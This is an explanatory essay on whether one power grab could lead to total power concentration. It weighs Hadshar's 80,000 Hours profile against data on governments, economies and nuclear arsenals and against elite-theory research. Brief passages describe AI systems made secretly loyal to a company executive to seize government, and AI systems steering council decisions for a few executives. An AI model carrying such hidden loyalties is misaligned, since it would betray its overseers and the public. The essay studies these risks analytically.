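# Does any single institution make all the important decisions, and how far is one power grab from total control?

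## What does the claim say, and what would count as total concentration?

Power concentration is the gathering of control over a society into fewer hands. It comes in degrees, and every society has some of it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in total concentration, the extreme case in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. One route to it might begin with a power grab, the illegitimate seizure of control over an institution by a person or small group, such as when officers storm a presidential palace or a president cancels the next election. Many power grabs have succeeded, but none has given anyone control of the world. How far a first successful power grab would be from total concentration depends a good deal on what people mean by these terms.

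*Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a short version of the argument. "There's no single institution today which makes all of the important decisions," she writes, and she includes the most powerful government in the world. Someone who seizes one institution might therefore still be far from deciding everything that matters. She adds that the seizure could still be a very important incremental step towards total concentration, or the last step if power had already become very concentrated by other means. A footnote gives the example of a power grab over the United States or China, which could turn into world dominance if that country also led in AI development.

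Hadshar is qualifying her own warning here. At the end of her account of how AI could help someone seize a government, she explains why such a seizure would not automatically amount to extreme power concentration as she defines it. The same profile gives the problem 80,000 Hours' highest priority rating, and she does not list the long path among the main arguments against working on it. Her reasons for thinking that power might stay distributed are that AI capabilities may level off, existing regulation may be adequate, and would-be usurpers may not trust AI systems that could turn on them. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the piece, Hadshar calls it an interim overview of a subject on which no consensus exists yet. The long path is a hedged remark in a longer argument, not a worked-out theory of how power grabs unfold.

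### The premise and the inference

The claim starts from the premise that many institutions share the important decisions, and infers that someone who seizes one of them is still far from deciding everything. The inference can fail even if the premise is true. If fifty bodies share the decisions but forty-nine depend on the fiftieth for orders, money or electricity, whoever seizes the fiftieth has little left to do. The inference can also fail if the other forty-nine could resist but each waits for another to go first. Something similar happens in real coups. Hadshar points to cases in which a few battalions took a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

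So the inference holds only if the other institutions are independent enough that controlling each one takes a separate effort. Hadshar does not argue for this assumption, and it cannot be settled in general. A court in the captured capital and a rival nuclear power on another continent are both "other institutions", but they are unlikely to be equally hard to control.

The word "long" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the path has many steps, that it takes a long time, or that the winner is unlikely to reach the end. A step here is one further institution, group or rival state that the winner must capture, replace, bypass or make comply. A path can be long in one of these senses but not in another, though people often confuse them because a path with many steps usually takes a while and often goes wrong.

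A path to total control can have more steps than another and still be more likely to succeed. If a usurper must complete *n* steps, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of completing step *i* given success at all the earlier steps, then the chance of completing the whole path is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. With invented numbers, ten steps at 90% each give about a 35% chance of success, while two steps at 50% each give 25%. The later chances may also be higher than the early ones, since every institution the usurper captures supplies money, staff or guns for the next attempt.

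The number of steps left before total control doesn't determine how long they would take. A new ruler might replace the heads of ten ministries in an afternoon, while a single rival state might hold out for forty years. Probability also depends on motive, which neither the number of steps nor the time reflects, since many people who want to rule a country don't want to rule the world. Estimating the risk of total concentration ultimately requires the probability, but someone who hopes to organise resistance after a coup cares at least as much about the time.

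In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she imagined power grabs often happening "at the end of some long, messy process". By then the world might look so different that "some weird new AI–human organisation" seizes power, and present-day ideas for protecting the US government from coups would be irrelevant. She also expected there could be several power grabs, over different organisations or at different times. If she is right, much of the path to total control may come before the decisive power grab, and it is unclear which successful power grab to start measuring from.

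### Institutions, power and important decisions

An institution is a lasting organisation or office with its own rules and its own authority to decide, such as a court, an army, a central bank or a company. By that definition a national government contains many institutions, but Hadshar uses the word more loosely and treats a whole government as one. She explains in a footnote on coups that she means to cover any scenario in which a small group ends up with consolidated, ultimate control over the government. By that point the usurper has already dealt with the courts, the legislature and the generals, and the remaining path to total control runs mostly through other countries and any private organisations that still act independently. All of the domestic work is still to come when soldiers first take the palace. People who agree on every fact about a coup could therefore disagree about how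 far it was from total control, because they measure from different points.

The usual starting point for defining power is the work of the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Power is therefore a matter of degree, and money, force, persuasion and legal office all count as sources of it if they work, while a title that nobody obeys does not.

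Weber's definition also helps with the word "all" in total concentration. Hadshar usually says that a few people have the *power* to make all the important decisions, which means they can prevail whenever they care to. They don't have to make every decision themselves, which would be impossible. She illustrates the difference with a fictional story about two AI companies, whose executives become strong enough to take over the council that governs American AI and dictate terms to other nations. They never bother, because their AI systems draft the proposals and evaluate the options, and the decisions come out as the executives want.

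Nobody in this literature seems to define an important decision strictly, and Hadshar works by example. In the interview she mentions foreign policy, what gets investment, and shaping the information people see. Her fictional council decides on military AI procurement, infrastructure and income redistribution. More speculatively, she includes decisions about humanity's expansion into space. A reasonable test would be whether a choice affects the lives of very many people or narrows what anyone can choose later.

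Any list of important decisions goes out of date. Hadshar expects that the most important questions will come to be which AI systems people build, how they deploy them, and who gets access to the benefits. If that happened and only a few organisations had a say in the answers, fewer institutions would make the important decisions, even though no parliament, court or central bank had lost any formal authority. The premise that many institutions share the important decisions is therefore a claim about the present list, which is why the word "today" in Hadshar's sentence matters.

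### Two finishing lines

How far a power grab is from total control also depends on how total control is defined. In Hadshar's end state, a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* instead requires that AI enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that this disempowerment become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment might happen, for instance, because rulers with loyal AI systems no longer need the generals and senior officials who could once have removed them, or because automation means people can no longer gain leverage by withholding their labour.

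The two definitions often agree. A dictator who controls one large country while rivals flourish abroad meets neither, at least if "a majority of people" means most of humanity, as Stead and Hobbs's talk of global disempowerment suggests. But the definitions disagree about someone who rules the entire world for ten years and then falls. That ruler meets Hadshar's definition during those ten years but never meets Stead and Hobbs's, because the regime turned out to be reversible. Hadshar seems comfortable with this consequence. She told 80,000 Hours that she is sceptical of "forever" claims and that extreme concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only a decade.

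In the reverse case, a group has permanently shut most of humanity out of power, but a few independent states survive and still make some important decisions of their own. Stead and Hobbs's definition covers this case, but Hadshar's, taken strictly, does not. A usurper would therefore have to bring the remaining states under its control to meet Hadshar's definition, but could leave some of them independent and still meet Stead and Hobbs's if it made the exclusion permanent. It is hard to say in the abstract which threshold is further away, because conquering the last few rivals could be extremely difficult or very easy.

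People also disagree about how small the group holding power has to be. According to Hadshar's forum post, some people who worry about power concentration have in mind one ruler or a handful, while others worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Under the broader definition, a usurper who shared that power with a few thousand allies would already have achieved total concentration.

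The most awkward point for the long-path argument is that its premise is about the number of institutions, while the end state is about the number of people. A small group could span several institutions, with some members running companies and others running ministries or armies. If that group settled every important question among themselves, power would be totally concentrated even though no single institution made all the important decisions. Hadshar accepts this. When her interviewer asked whether power could be intolerably concentrated in the executives of several closely matched AI companies, she agreed, adding that the group might equally consist of government officials, or of some mixture of the two on the central committee of an international AI project.

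The premise alone does not show that power is widely held. We would also need to know that different people with different aims run the institutions, and that they obstruct one another in practice.

### Where a power grab starts

Power has several sources, and a usurper rarely begins with all of them. In *The sources of social power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four: ideological, economic, military and political. Roughly, ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and trade, military power from organised force, and political power from running a state. Who Rules America, a website by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, quotes Mann's description of the four as "overlapping and intersecting" networks. A bank's customers, a church's members and an army's recruits need not live in the same place or answer to the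 same people. Even as the world grew more connected between 1890 and 1945, Mann writes in his third volume, the process "crystallized in different, competing forms".

Stead and Hobbs use almost the same list, but include "epistemic" power, meaning control over facts and knowledge, alongside ideological power. They allow that any one source might be enough, provided it disempowers most people and lasts. Hadshar's end state looks more demanding, because a group that decides everything needs either all four sources or one so dominant that the other three follow.

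Mann's scheme is useful for comparing power grabs because it shows which kinds of power the winner still lacks. In a military coup, soldiers or officers use force, or the threat of it, to remove the government. The force can be very small. Hadshar cites the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. People who win this way have some military power but need to acquire political power quickly, because someone has to collect taxes and run the ministries.

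In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader who already holds political office removes the limits on that office, for example by cancelling an election or ignoring the courts. The leader is formally in charge of the civil service and the army from the start, but either may refuse to obey an unlawful order. An elected government can also remove the checks on itself gradually, which is called democratic backsliding. Hadshar concedes that the line between backsliding and a self-coup is blurry and political. She adds that democracies seldom backslide all the way to dictatorship, and that mature democracies almost never suffer coups.

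A company that tries to seize control starts with economic power. In Hadshar's example, the chief executive of an AI company has the firm's systems made secretly loyal to the executive personally, sells them to the government and the armed forces, and later uses that loyalty to take control. The executive commands no force until the state has installed the systems. The executive may also have to take over the company first, because a chief executive answers to a board and depends on engineers who could notice and object.

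## Does any one body make the important decisions today?

The easiest way to test whether many institutions share the important decisions is to pick some of those decisions and find out who makes them. The United States, China and the European Union (EU) are good places to look, since together they produce about 60% of the world's output. It also matters who can block each decision. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change.

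| Decision | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | The president decides alone. Nobody has a legal veto, though officers may refuse an unlawful order. | Top party leaders, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Outsiders don't know who could block an order. | No EU body. The French president controls the only arsenal belonging to a member state, and no other member has a veto. |
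| Interest rates | A committee of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Congress could change the law it works under. | The central bank, with the approval of the State Council (the cabinet). Party leaders can overrule both. | The European Central Bank for the 21 euro countries, and national central banks for the other six. No government has a veto. |
| Taxes | Congress for federal taxes, subject to a presidential veto that two-thirds of each chamber can override. States and cities set their own. | The legislature and the State Council, under party direction. | National parliaments. Any one of 27 governments can block an EU tax law. |
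| War | Congress can declare war, but presidents often order military action without a declaration. Congress can refuse the money. | On paper, the legislature. In practice, party leaders and the Central Military Commission. | Each national government. Any one of them can block a joint EU military mission. |
| Trade rules | Congress, which has lent presidents wide powers over tariffs. Courts can strike down tariffs that exceed those powers. | The State Council and its ministries. Party leaders can overrule them. | The European Commission negotiates. A large enough minority of governments, or the European Parliament, can block most agreements. |
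| Criminal law | State legislatures for most crimes, Congress for federal ones. Governors and presidents can veto bills, and courts can strike down laws. | The legislature, under party direction. Courts cannot strike down its laws. | National parliaments, within some minimum EU rules. Courts in most members can strike down laws. |
| Large investments | Companies, investors and lenders. Federal, state and local regulators can refuse approval. | State-owned and private companies, state banks and local governments. Planning agencies and party leaders can stop a project. | Companies and national governments. The Commission can block subsidies and large mergers. |
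| What the public reads | Publishers, online platforms and readers. Courts prevent most government censorship. | Publishers and platforms, under party and state censors who can remove almost anything. | Publishers, platforms and readers. Courts and regulators can order the removal of illegal material. |

In the United States, Congress and the president each take part in more than half of these decisions, and one can usually obstruct the other. State legislatures write most of the criminal law without needing either. In China, formally separate bodies make many of the decisions, but the leaders of the Communist Party can overrule nearly all of them. Counting the institutions in the Chinese constitution would therefore badly overstate how many independent opponents a usurper would face. The EU acts as one body on trade, but mostly leaves taxes, war and criminal law to its 27 member governments.

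Several governments can hold the same power without being able to stop each other from using it. Each nuclear-armed state, for example, can use its weapons without permission from the rest, so someone who captured one of these states could start a nuclear war but could not disarm the others. An EU tax law, by contrast, needs every member government to agree, so someone who captured one government could block a law but not pass one.

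Millions of firms and people choose what to invest in and what to read, so there is no single decision for a new ruler to seize. The ruler could change the overall outcome only by regulating or replacing a great many of those firms and people.

Public spending gives another rough measure of how centralised power is within a country. The US federal government accounts for well over half of American public spending, including its grants to the states. In China, local governments do roughly 85% of the spending in the main public budget. The EU's budget is about 1% of its members' combined income, while their national and local governments spend around half of that income.

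These shares are a poor guide to who is in charge. Most US federal money goes on pensions, health care and debt interest. Earlier laws and borrowing have largely committed that money, so nobody now in office freely decides how to spend it. China's share, by contrast, understates central control, because party leaders in Beijing choose the provincial officials who spend the money.

### Economies, arsenals and populations

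The United States, the largest national economy, produced about $30.8 trillion of goods and services in 2025. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output that year at about $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. The American share was therefore 26%, slightly above the quarter that 80,000 Hours gave as the most any country earns. China's share was about 16.5%.

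The order changes if the comparison adjusts for differences in prices, so that a haircut counts the same in China as in the United States. Using this adjustment, called purchasing power parity, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China at 19.6% of world output in 2025, the United States at 14.6% and the euro area at 11.4%. Market exchange rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity what it can pay people to do at home. No country comes close to half on either measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) also counts everything that the people and firms in a country produce, not just what its government controls, so seizing the US government would not give someone command of 26% of the world economy.

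Companies are much smaller than the biggest states. Amazon's 2025 revenue was $716.9 billion, just ahead of the $713.2 billion Walmart reported for its latest fiscal year (Estrada, 2026, in *Fortune*). Each figure equals about 0.6% of world output. 80,000 Hours found the same percentage when Walmart was still the largest company, with revenue of $680 billion.

Even 0.6% overstates Walmart's size, because revenue and GDP measure different things. GDP counts value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus what it buys from other firms to produce it. A shop that buys a shirt for $15 and sells it for $20 has $20 of revenue but adds at most $5 of value. Retailers buy most of what they sell, so Walmart's share would be a good deal smaller if measured by value added.

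Revenue can also understate a company's power. If hospitals, banks and ministries all run their software on one firm's computers, that firm could do harm far out of proportion to its sales by switching them off. The same may be true of firms that control AI models and chips.

Military power is more concentrated than economic power, at least by one crude count. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia held around 83% of the stockpiled warheads, and China had about 620 warheads.

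The two largest nuclear powers have not had to declare their deployed strategic forces since the last treaty requiring it expired in February 2026, so these numbers have become less certain. The smaller arsenals also matter more than their size suggests. A state with a few dozen deliverable warheads may be able to deter an invasion by a state with thousands, so each of the nine nuclear states is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to rule the world by force.

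Researchers also count how many people have a say in choosing their government. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of scholars to rate countries on the fairness of elections, freedom of expression, limits on the executive and much else. Based on the ratings for the end of 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, lived in the autocracies and 2.2 billion in the democracies. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also effectively restrain the government.

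Some countries fall close to the line between democracy and autocracy, and Nord and colleagues say the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. In 2005, 50% of people lived in autocracies, and that share has risen by 24 percentage points in the twenty years since. India, with about 18% of the world's population, accounts for most of the rise because V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not sufficiently free and fair.

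The V-Dem figures describe how power is distributed within countries, not between them. The 92 autocracies have separate governments, many of them hostile to one another. So billions of people can lack any real say in who governs them while the world remains far from having one ruler.

### The US presidency

The US president is probably the individual with the most power to affect people in other countries. Presidents can order a nuclear strike, send forces into action, pardon federal crimes and recognise foreign governments without anyone's prior consent. Trade policy in 2025 showed how far the office can reach. American measures raised tariffs to levels not seen in a century, according to the IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), while tariffs on American exports barely changed. Trading partners were free to retaliate, but most preferred to negotiate or wait.

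The president's control over the federal government has also grown. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Donald Trump did not need to give a good reason to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ruling overturned an almost century-old precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of that commission and roughly two dozen other agencies from such dismissals. A president who wants a regulator to change its policies can now replace the people who run it.

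The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. In a second ruling on the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the court found that the administration had not given a member of its board a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls this ruling narrow. Presidents still need cause to dismiss board members, but they nominate replacements when seats fall vacant. The board holds seven of the twelve votes on interest rates, so a president with a cooperative Senate could gain a friendly majority over time without firing anyone.

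The *Slaughter* ruling does not directly settle whether presidents can also remove lower-ranking officials and career civil servants at will, but it gives a basis for arguing that they can, according to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026).

None of this lets a president pass a tax, spend money that Congress has not approved, rewrite a state's criminal code or dismiss a judge. These limits depend on other people's willingness to enforce them, and some evidence suggests that Congress has become less willing. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in the United States in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Nord and colleagues describe Trump's second term as a "rapid and aggressive concentration of powers in the presidency". They also find that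 American elections remain largely unaffected, so voters can still change who controls Congress. V-Dem's scores are expert judgements of how well the checks work, and reasonable people could score the same year differently, but it would be hard to argue that the presidency has become weaker.

### China's Politburo Standing Committee

The Politburo Standing Committee, a group of seven at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, faces fewer domestic obstacles than any US president. The party's leaders choose the country's generals, provincial governors and heads of the largest state-owned companies. No court can overturn their decisions, and the full legislature has never voted down a bill they put before it. The committee would be a good answer if the question were only about China.

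Xi Jinping might be an even better answer. He leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which none of the committee's other six members sit on. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the state presidency, which he also holds, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader. The committee meets in secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the other members change his mind or whether they could remove him. Formally, the party's much larger Central Committee elects all seven members, but nobody has seen it reject the leadership's choices in recent decades.

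The committee's power is most obviously limited outside China. It governs 17.5% of the world's people and has about 5% of the world's nuclear warheads. It can make access to the Chinese market conditional on political favours, and many foreign firms and governments will comply, but it cannot set American interest rates, write Indian law or order a Dutch company to sell it machinery. At home it has the final say on almost everything, but it relies on local governments for most public spending and on millions of firms for most production. Like every dictatorship, it has trouble getting people to carry out its orders as intended.

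### The UN Security Council

On paper, the United Nations (UN) Security Council comes closest to a world authority. The UN's members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and when it finds a threat to international peace it can impose sanctions or authorise war. It has occasionally gone further. After the attacks of September 2001, it in effect wrote criminal law for the whole world by requiring every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

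The UN Security Council's rules make such decisions rare. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. The council therefore can't act against any of the five, or against a state that one of them is determined to protect. It has no army or tax revenue, and relies on member states to enforce its decisions. North Korea has been under the council's sanctions since 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

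The council would also be a poor target for a power grab, because its members are governments, which tell their ambassadors how to vote. Anyone who wanted to control it would have to control at least nine governments, including all five permanent members, and would then have little need for the council.

### How concentrated power already is

The world's decisions could be made by many people who all belong to a small, privileged minority. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them. 80,000 Hours also notes in the same profile that global income inequality is falling. A trillion dollars would pay for less than two months of US federal spending, and the three men couldn't spend it all at once, because much of it is in shares whose price would drop if they tried to sell. Their wealth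 gives them control of large companies and easy access to politicians, which is considerable power by Weber's definition, but it does not let them set taxes or command an army.

Inequality is better evidence about who has no power. Someone living on $3 a day has almost no influence over any of the eight decisions in the table, however many institutions share them. Wealth figures can't show whether the people at the top act together as one elite behind many institutions.

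The recent record of political leaders is more worrying for the premise. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries, with 41% of the world's population, were becoming more autocratic in 2025, while only 18 were becoming more democratic. Often the leader has removed exactly the kind of veto player that would stand in a usurper's way:

- In El Salvador, the party of President Nayib Bukele used its control of the legislature to replace the senior judges and, in 2025, to abolish presidential term limits.
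- In Kuwait, the emir dissolved the National Assembly in 2024 and suspended it indefinitely.
- In Hungary, V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell further between 2009 and 2025 than in any other country now on a sustained decline, as Viktor Orbán's government gradually removed the checks on itself.
- In Mexico, the ruling party holds both the presidency and a majority in the legislature, and has introduced elections for judges, which Nord and colleagues say politicised the courts.

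Democratic decline does not always give a country's leader more power. Peru has become less democratic since 2021, but some scholars blame its legislature, and the country has had seven presidents in that time.

These changes shorten the path to control of a particular country. An officer who overthrew the emir of Kuwait would not have to deal with a sitting parliament, because the emir has already dissolved it. The changes do much less to shorten the path to control of the world, since Bukele's gains in El Salvador give him no authority in Guatemala. National and global control are hardest to separate in the United States and China. Together they produce more than 40% of world output at market exchange rates, so when either country's leader escapes a domestic check, other governments have more to fear from what that leader decides alone.

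## Could one elite rule through many separate institutions?

Even if many institutions share the important decisions, the same small group may run most of those institutions. A president, a central banker and a newspaper owner might have gone to the same schools, sit on the same boards and want the same things. Elite theorists think modern democracies work roughly this way, with a small, cohesive group making the major decisions, whichever institution announces them. Pluralists think different groups win on different issues and none wins everywhere.

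### Mills, Dahl and New Haven

The best-known American version of elite theory is *The Power Elite* (1956), by the sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills argued that the people at the top of the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the federal government made the biggest national decisions, especially those about war and peace. In his view, Congress and most lobbies bargained over lesser matters at what he called the middle levels of power, and ordinary citizens had little organised influence.

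Mills thought the members of this elite agreed because they had similar backgrounds, mixed socially and moved easily from one hierarchy to another, more than because they conspired. When he was writing, the president was a former general, and the secretary of defence, Charles Wilson, had run General Motors. If Mills was right, counting Congress as a separate obstacle to a usurper overstates its independence, because others settle the largest questions before it votes.

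The political scientist Robert Dahl replied in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that theories of this kind can be almost impossible to disprove. If a community's visible leaders disagree, a believer can say that a hidden group is really in charge, and if that group disagrees too, that another is hidden behind it. Dahl set three conditions for a fair test: the supposed elite must be a well-defined group, there must be a fair sample of important decisions on which it wants something different from other groups, and it must regularly get its way in those cases. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had studied the leaders of Atlanta, had seriously tried to examine a series of cases.

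The condition about disagreement matters most. If rich and poor both want a new motorway and the government builds it, the outcome doesn't show who had the power. Dahl also pointed out that a group's real power depends on its unity as well as its resources. The officers of most armies could probably take over the government if they all wanted to, but such agreement is rare.

Dahl ran his own test in New Haven, Connecticut. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced who had successfully proposed or blocked policies in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He found largely different people in each area, with the mayor as the main exception. For instance, business leaders cared about redevelopment but had little to do with the schools.

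According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, a tight oligarchy of Yankee patricians dominated New Haven and monopolised wealth, education and social standing until the rise of Jacksonian democracy in the early nineteenth century. Dahl thought that these resources had since become divided among different people, a pattern he called "dispersed inequalities". Someone who lacked one resource, such as money, might have another, such as votes or expertise. The city was still very unequal, but the inequalities no longer all favoured the same families.

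One city is weak evidence about a country, and Dahl conceded that New Haven was unusual in its long history of two-party competition and its vigorous political leadership in the 1950s. City governments also don't make decisions about war, which was Mills's main concern. Domhoff restudied New Haven in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and concluded that business leaders and Yale University had shaped redevelopment much more than Dahl thought.

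Atlanta may have had a ruling elite even if another city did not, and countries could differ in the same way. Hunter identified Atlanta's leaders by asking well-informed residents who was powerful, which risks measuring reputation instead of power. But Domhoff's *Who Rules America?* cites later studies of the city that also traced actual decisions and still supported Hunter. Domhoff is an elite theorist himself, so he is not neutral.

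### Keeping issues off the agenda

Dahl's method counts only the disputes that happen. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power also has a second face, the ability to confine politics to safe issues. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps for fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, so the minutes would show no disagreement.

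Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) describes a larger example. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago regulated air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary waited because it depended on one company, US Steel, and local politicians expected trouble if they raised the subject. The company hardly had to lobby, so anyone who looked only for contested votes on pollution in Gary during the 1950s would have missed its influence.

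In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people want. He argued that this is the most effective way to avoid conflict, because people never develop a grievance. Tenants who believe that their landlord's rule is natural or God-given won't organise against it.

It is hard to tell these tenants apart from people who are simply content. Lukes suggested watching what happens when the control loosens. If apparently satisfied people start demanding change as soon as it is safe, they probably weren't satisfied before. The test is sensible but can seldom be run, and without it the theory is open to Dahl's complaint, since a determined believer could read any agreement as manipulation. Claims about the third dimension are more convincing when somebody can show who did the shaping and how, as with state censorship.

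Agenda control also tends to be better at preventing things than at making them happen. US Steel kept pollution out of Gary's politics for years, but that doesn't mean it could have got the police to arrest the mayor. An elite with this kind of power is a serious obstacle to reform, but seizing the government requires people to follow new and probably illegal orders, and controlling the agenda helps little with that.

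### Whose preferences become policy?

The most famous attempt to measure elite influence across a whole country is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether Americans favoured particular policy changes. For each change, they estimated support among people on the median income and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

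The preferences of affluent citizens, interest groups and average citizens each predicted what the government did when tested separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into the same statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. For average citizens it was 0.03, down from 0.64 when their preferences were tested alone. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but apparently only because richer people or organised groups wanted it too. Journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a stronger claim than Gilens and Page had made.

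The two income groups want almost the same things. Their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Bashir (2015) argued that this makes the estimates unreliable. He simulated a world in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and found that the method still put their influence near zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and found that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets and kept an unrepresentative remainder. Without this filter and another step that had shrunk the coefficients, the figure fell below 1%, so Gilens seems to have won this exchange.

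Bashir also reports a simpler finding that does not depend on the simulation. The median-income group and the affluent disagreed on 185 questions, and the median group got its way 47% of the time. Dahl would have wanted to see cases like these, and the affluent won only slightly more than half of them. But 47% probably overstates average citizens' influence, because they were more likely than the affluent to oppose change, and two-thirds of all proposed changes did not happen anyway.

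The number of policy outcomes at stake may also be fairly small. Gilens rejected the idea that shared preferences are enough to keep the middle class well represented in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, part of a 2015 exchange with the political scientist Peter Enns. He found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1% of the proposals. He calculated that if middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes would have been different in more than two decades, or 1.1% of the total.

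A later paper by Enns, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), shows that another of Gilens's methods can mislead. To separate the income groups, Gilens had looked at the policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. These policies fall into two sets, those the affluent like more and those the poor like more. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor are more likely to be adopted. But the policies the affluent like more pass more often overall, and by definition the poor like them less. Combining the sets therefore makes low support among the poor look like an advantage, which cancels out the upward trend within each set. For the affluent, combining the sets exaggerates the trend. Statisticians call this kind of reversal or disappearance of a trend Simpson's paradox.

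The effect on the estimates is large. In the table, a higher number means that the group's support predicts adoption more strongly. "The poor" are people at the 10th percentile of income.

| Analysis by Enns | The poor | The affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's method, real data | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Real data, allowing for the difference between the piles | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gilens's method, simulated world where both groups have equal influence | −0.01 | 0.49 |

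Enns also warns against concluding that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When he simulated a world in which only the affluent mattered and corrected for Simpson's paradox, the estimates were still nearly equal, at 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. Even where the two groups differ by ten points, their preferences are too similar to tell whose support made the difference. He had more success comparing the public as a whole with interest groups, because their positions are quite distinct. The public's preferences and interest groups' positions both predicted policy, and the positions of business groups were no better a predictor than the public's preferences.

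Researchers have reported unequal influence in other countries, including the Netherlands and Norway, but some relied on the same preference gaps, so Enns's criticism applies to their work too. Across countries and methods, researchers usually find that better-off people have substantially more influence, but that policies end up only modestly closer to what they want.

None of this tests Mills's theory directly, because people at the 90th percentile of income aren't the elite he described. Enns puts family income at that level at just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. In an exchange with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman said it was hard to imagine that political influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the 100th. Enns agreed,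 but said these surveys can't measure it. Gelman also pointed out that Andrew Cuomo had recently lost the New York mayoral election despite rich people's financial support.

The 1,779 survey questions are also unlikely to cover anything an elite has kept off the agenda, a form of power Bachrach and Baratz described, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion. A reader commenting on Gelman's post suggested that the top 1% might rule while disagreeing with each other, so that a proposal gets a serious hearing only if some faction of them supports it. The reader admitted this was a guess, but it fits the evidence at least as well as a united elite does. Very rich people would then have a collective veto over what politicians discuss, but a usurper could not win them over as a bloc.

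### Who controls the largest companies?

Shareholders can also connect companies that look separate. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, used 2007 data to map the ownership links among 43,060 transnational companies and their shareholders. At the center of the network is a small core of companies, most of them financial, that own shares in one another directly or through chains of other firms. Other investors own shares in the core, and the core owns shares in other companies. Vitali and colleagues calculated that 147 companies in the core held nearly 40% of the control over the value of all the transnational companies, and they write that the core can be seen as an economic "super-entity".

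They infer control from shareholdings, assuming that shares bring votes and votes bring influence over a company's strategy. In one version of the calculation, an owner with a majority of the shares counts as controlling the whole company and whatever that company controls. If a bank owns 51% of company A, and A owns 51% of company B, the bank counts as controlling all of B, even though its share of B's profits is only about 26% (0.51 × 0.51).

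This describes a family holding company quite well. It is less convincing for the banks and fund managers in the core, which hold many of their shares for clients and often own only a few per cent of a company. Many of them have little interest in telling a firm how to operate.

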